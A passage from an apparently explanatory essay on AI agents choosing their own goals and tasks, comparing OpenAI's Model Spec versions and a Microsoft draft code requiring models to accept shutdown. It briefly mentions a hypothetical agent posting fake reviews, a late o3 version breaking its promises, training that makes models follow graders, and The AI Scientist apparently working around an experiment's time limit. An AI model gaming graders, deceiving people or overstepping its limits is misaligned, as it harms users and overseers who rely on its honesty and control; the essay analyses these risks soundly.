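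This is still a series of inferences from simple models. A direct test would train two copies of a language model with the same amount of compute, one on tasks it wrote itself and one on equally varied tasks written by people, then compare their grader gaps. Replacing accurate checks with faulty ones for both copies would show how much of any difference came from the checks.

### What developers' rules allow

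*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. In the 2025 version, a section headed "No other objectives" allowed a model to pursue only goals that followed from the instructions that applied to it. The section barred the model from adopting other goals, such as preserving itself or accumulating resources, as ends in themselves.

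Taken literally, this OpenAI rule forbade intrinsic goals but permitted most self-set tasks. A dot that prepares a forgotten invoice does so to help its user. An agent that posts fake reviews for a business is also trying to help its user, and only OpenAI's other rules would stop it. The rule limited which ends a model could have but gave little guidance on choosing the means.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and the other four are minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under the Spec, models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries and subject to human oversight, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value. OpenAI says it made the change because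 more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

An agent with a loose directive is in that position, and the newer wording suits it better. A faithful agent would ask whether the owner of the business would want fake reviews, which is easy to answer. But the wording also relies more on the model's idea of what people value, which the model's tendencies can influence without it breaking any rule. Another problem arises if training makes models follow graders, since a model can know its developer's rules and still not follow them. The late version of o3 broke its promises even though it had read documents describing OpenAI's leadership as wanting honesty.

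Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task if the alternative is to work around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Under such a code, The AI Scientist would have had to let a slow experiment run out of time and report the failure.
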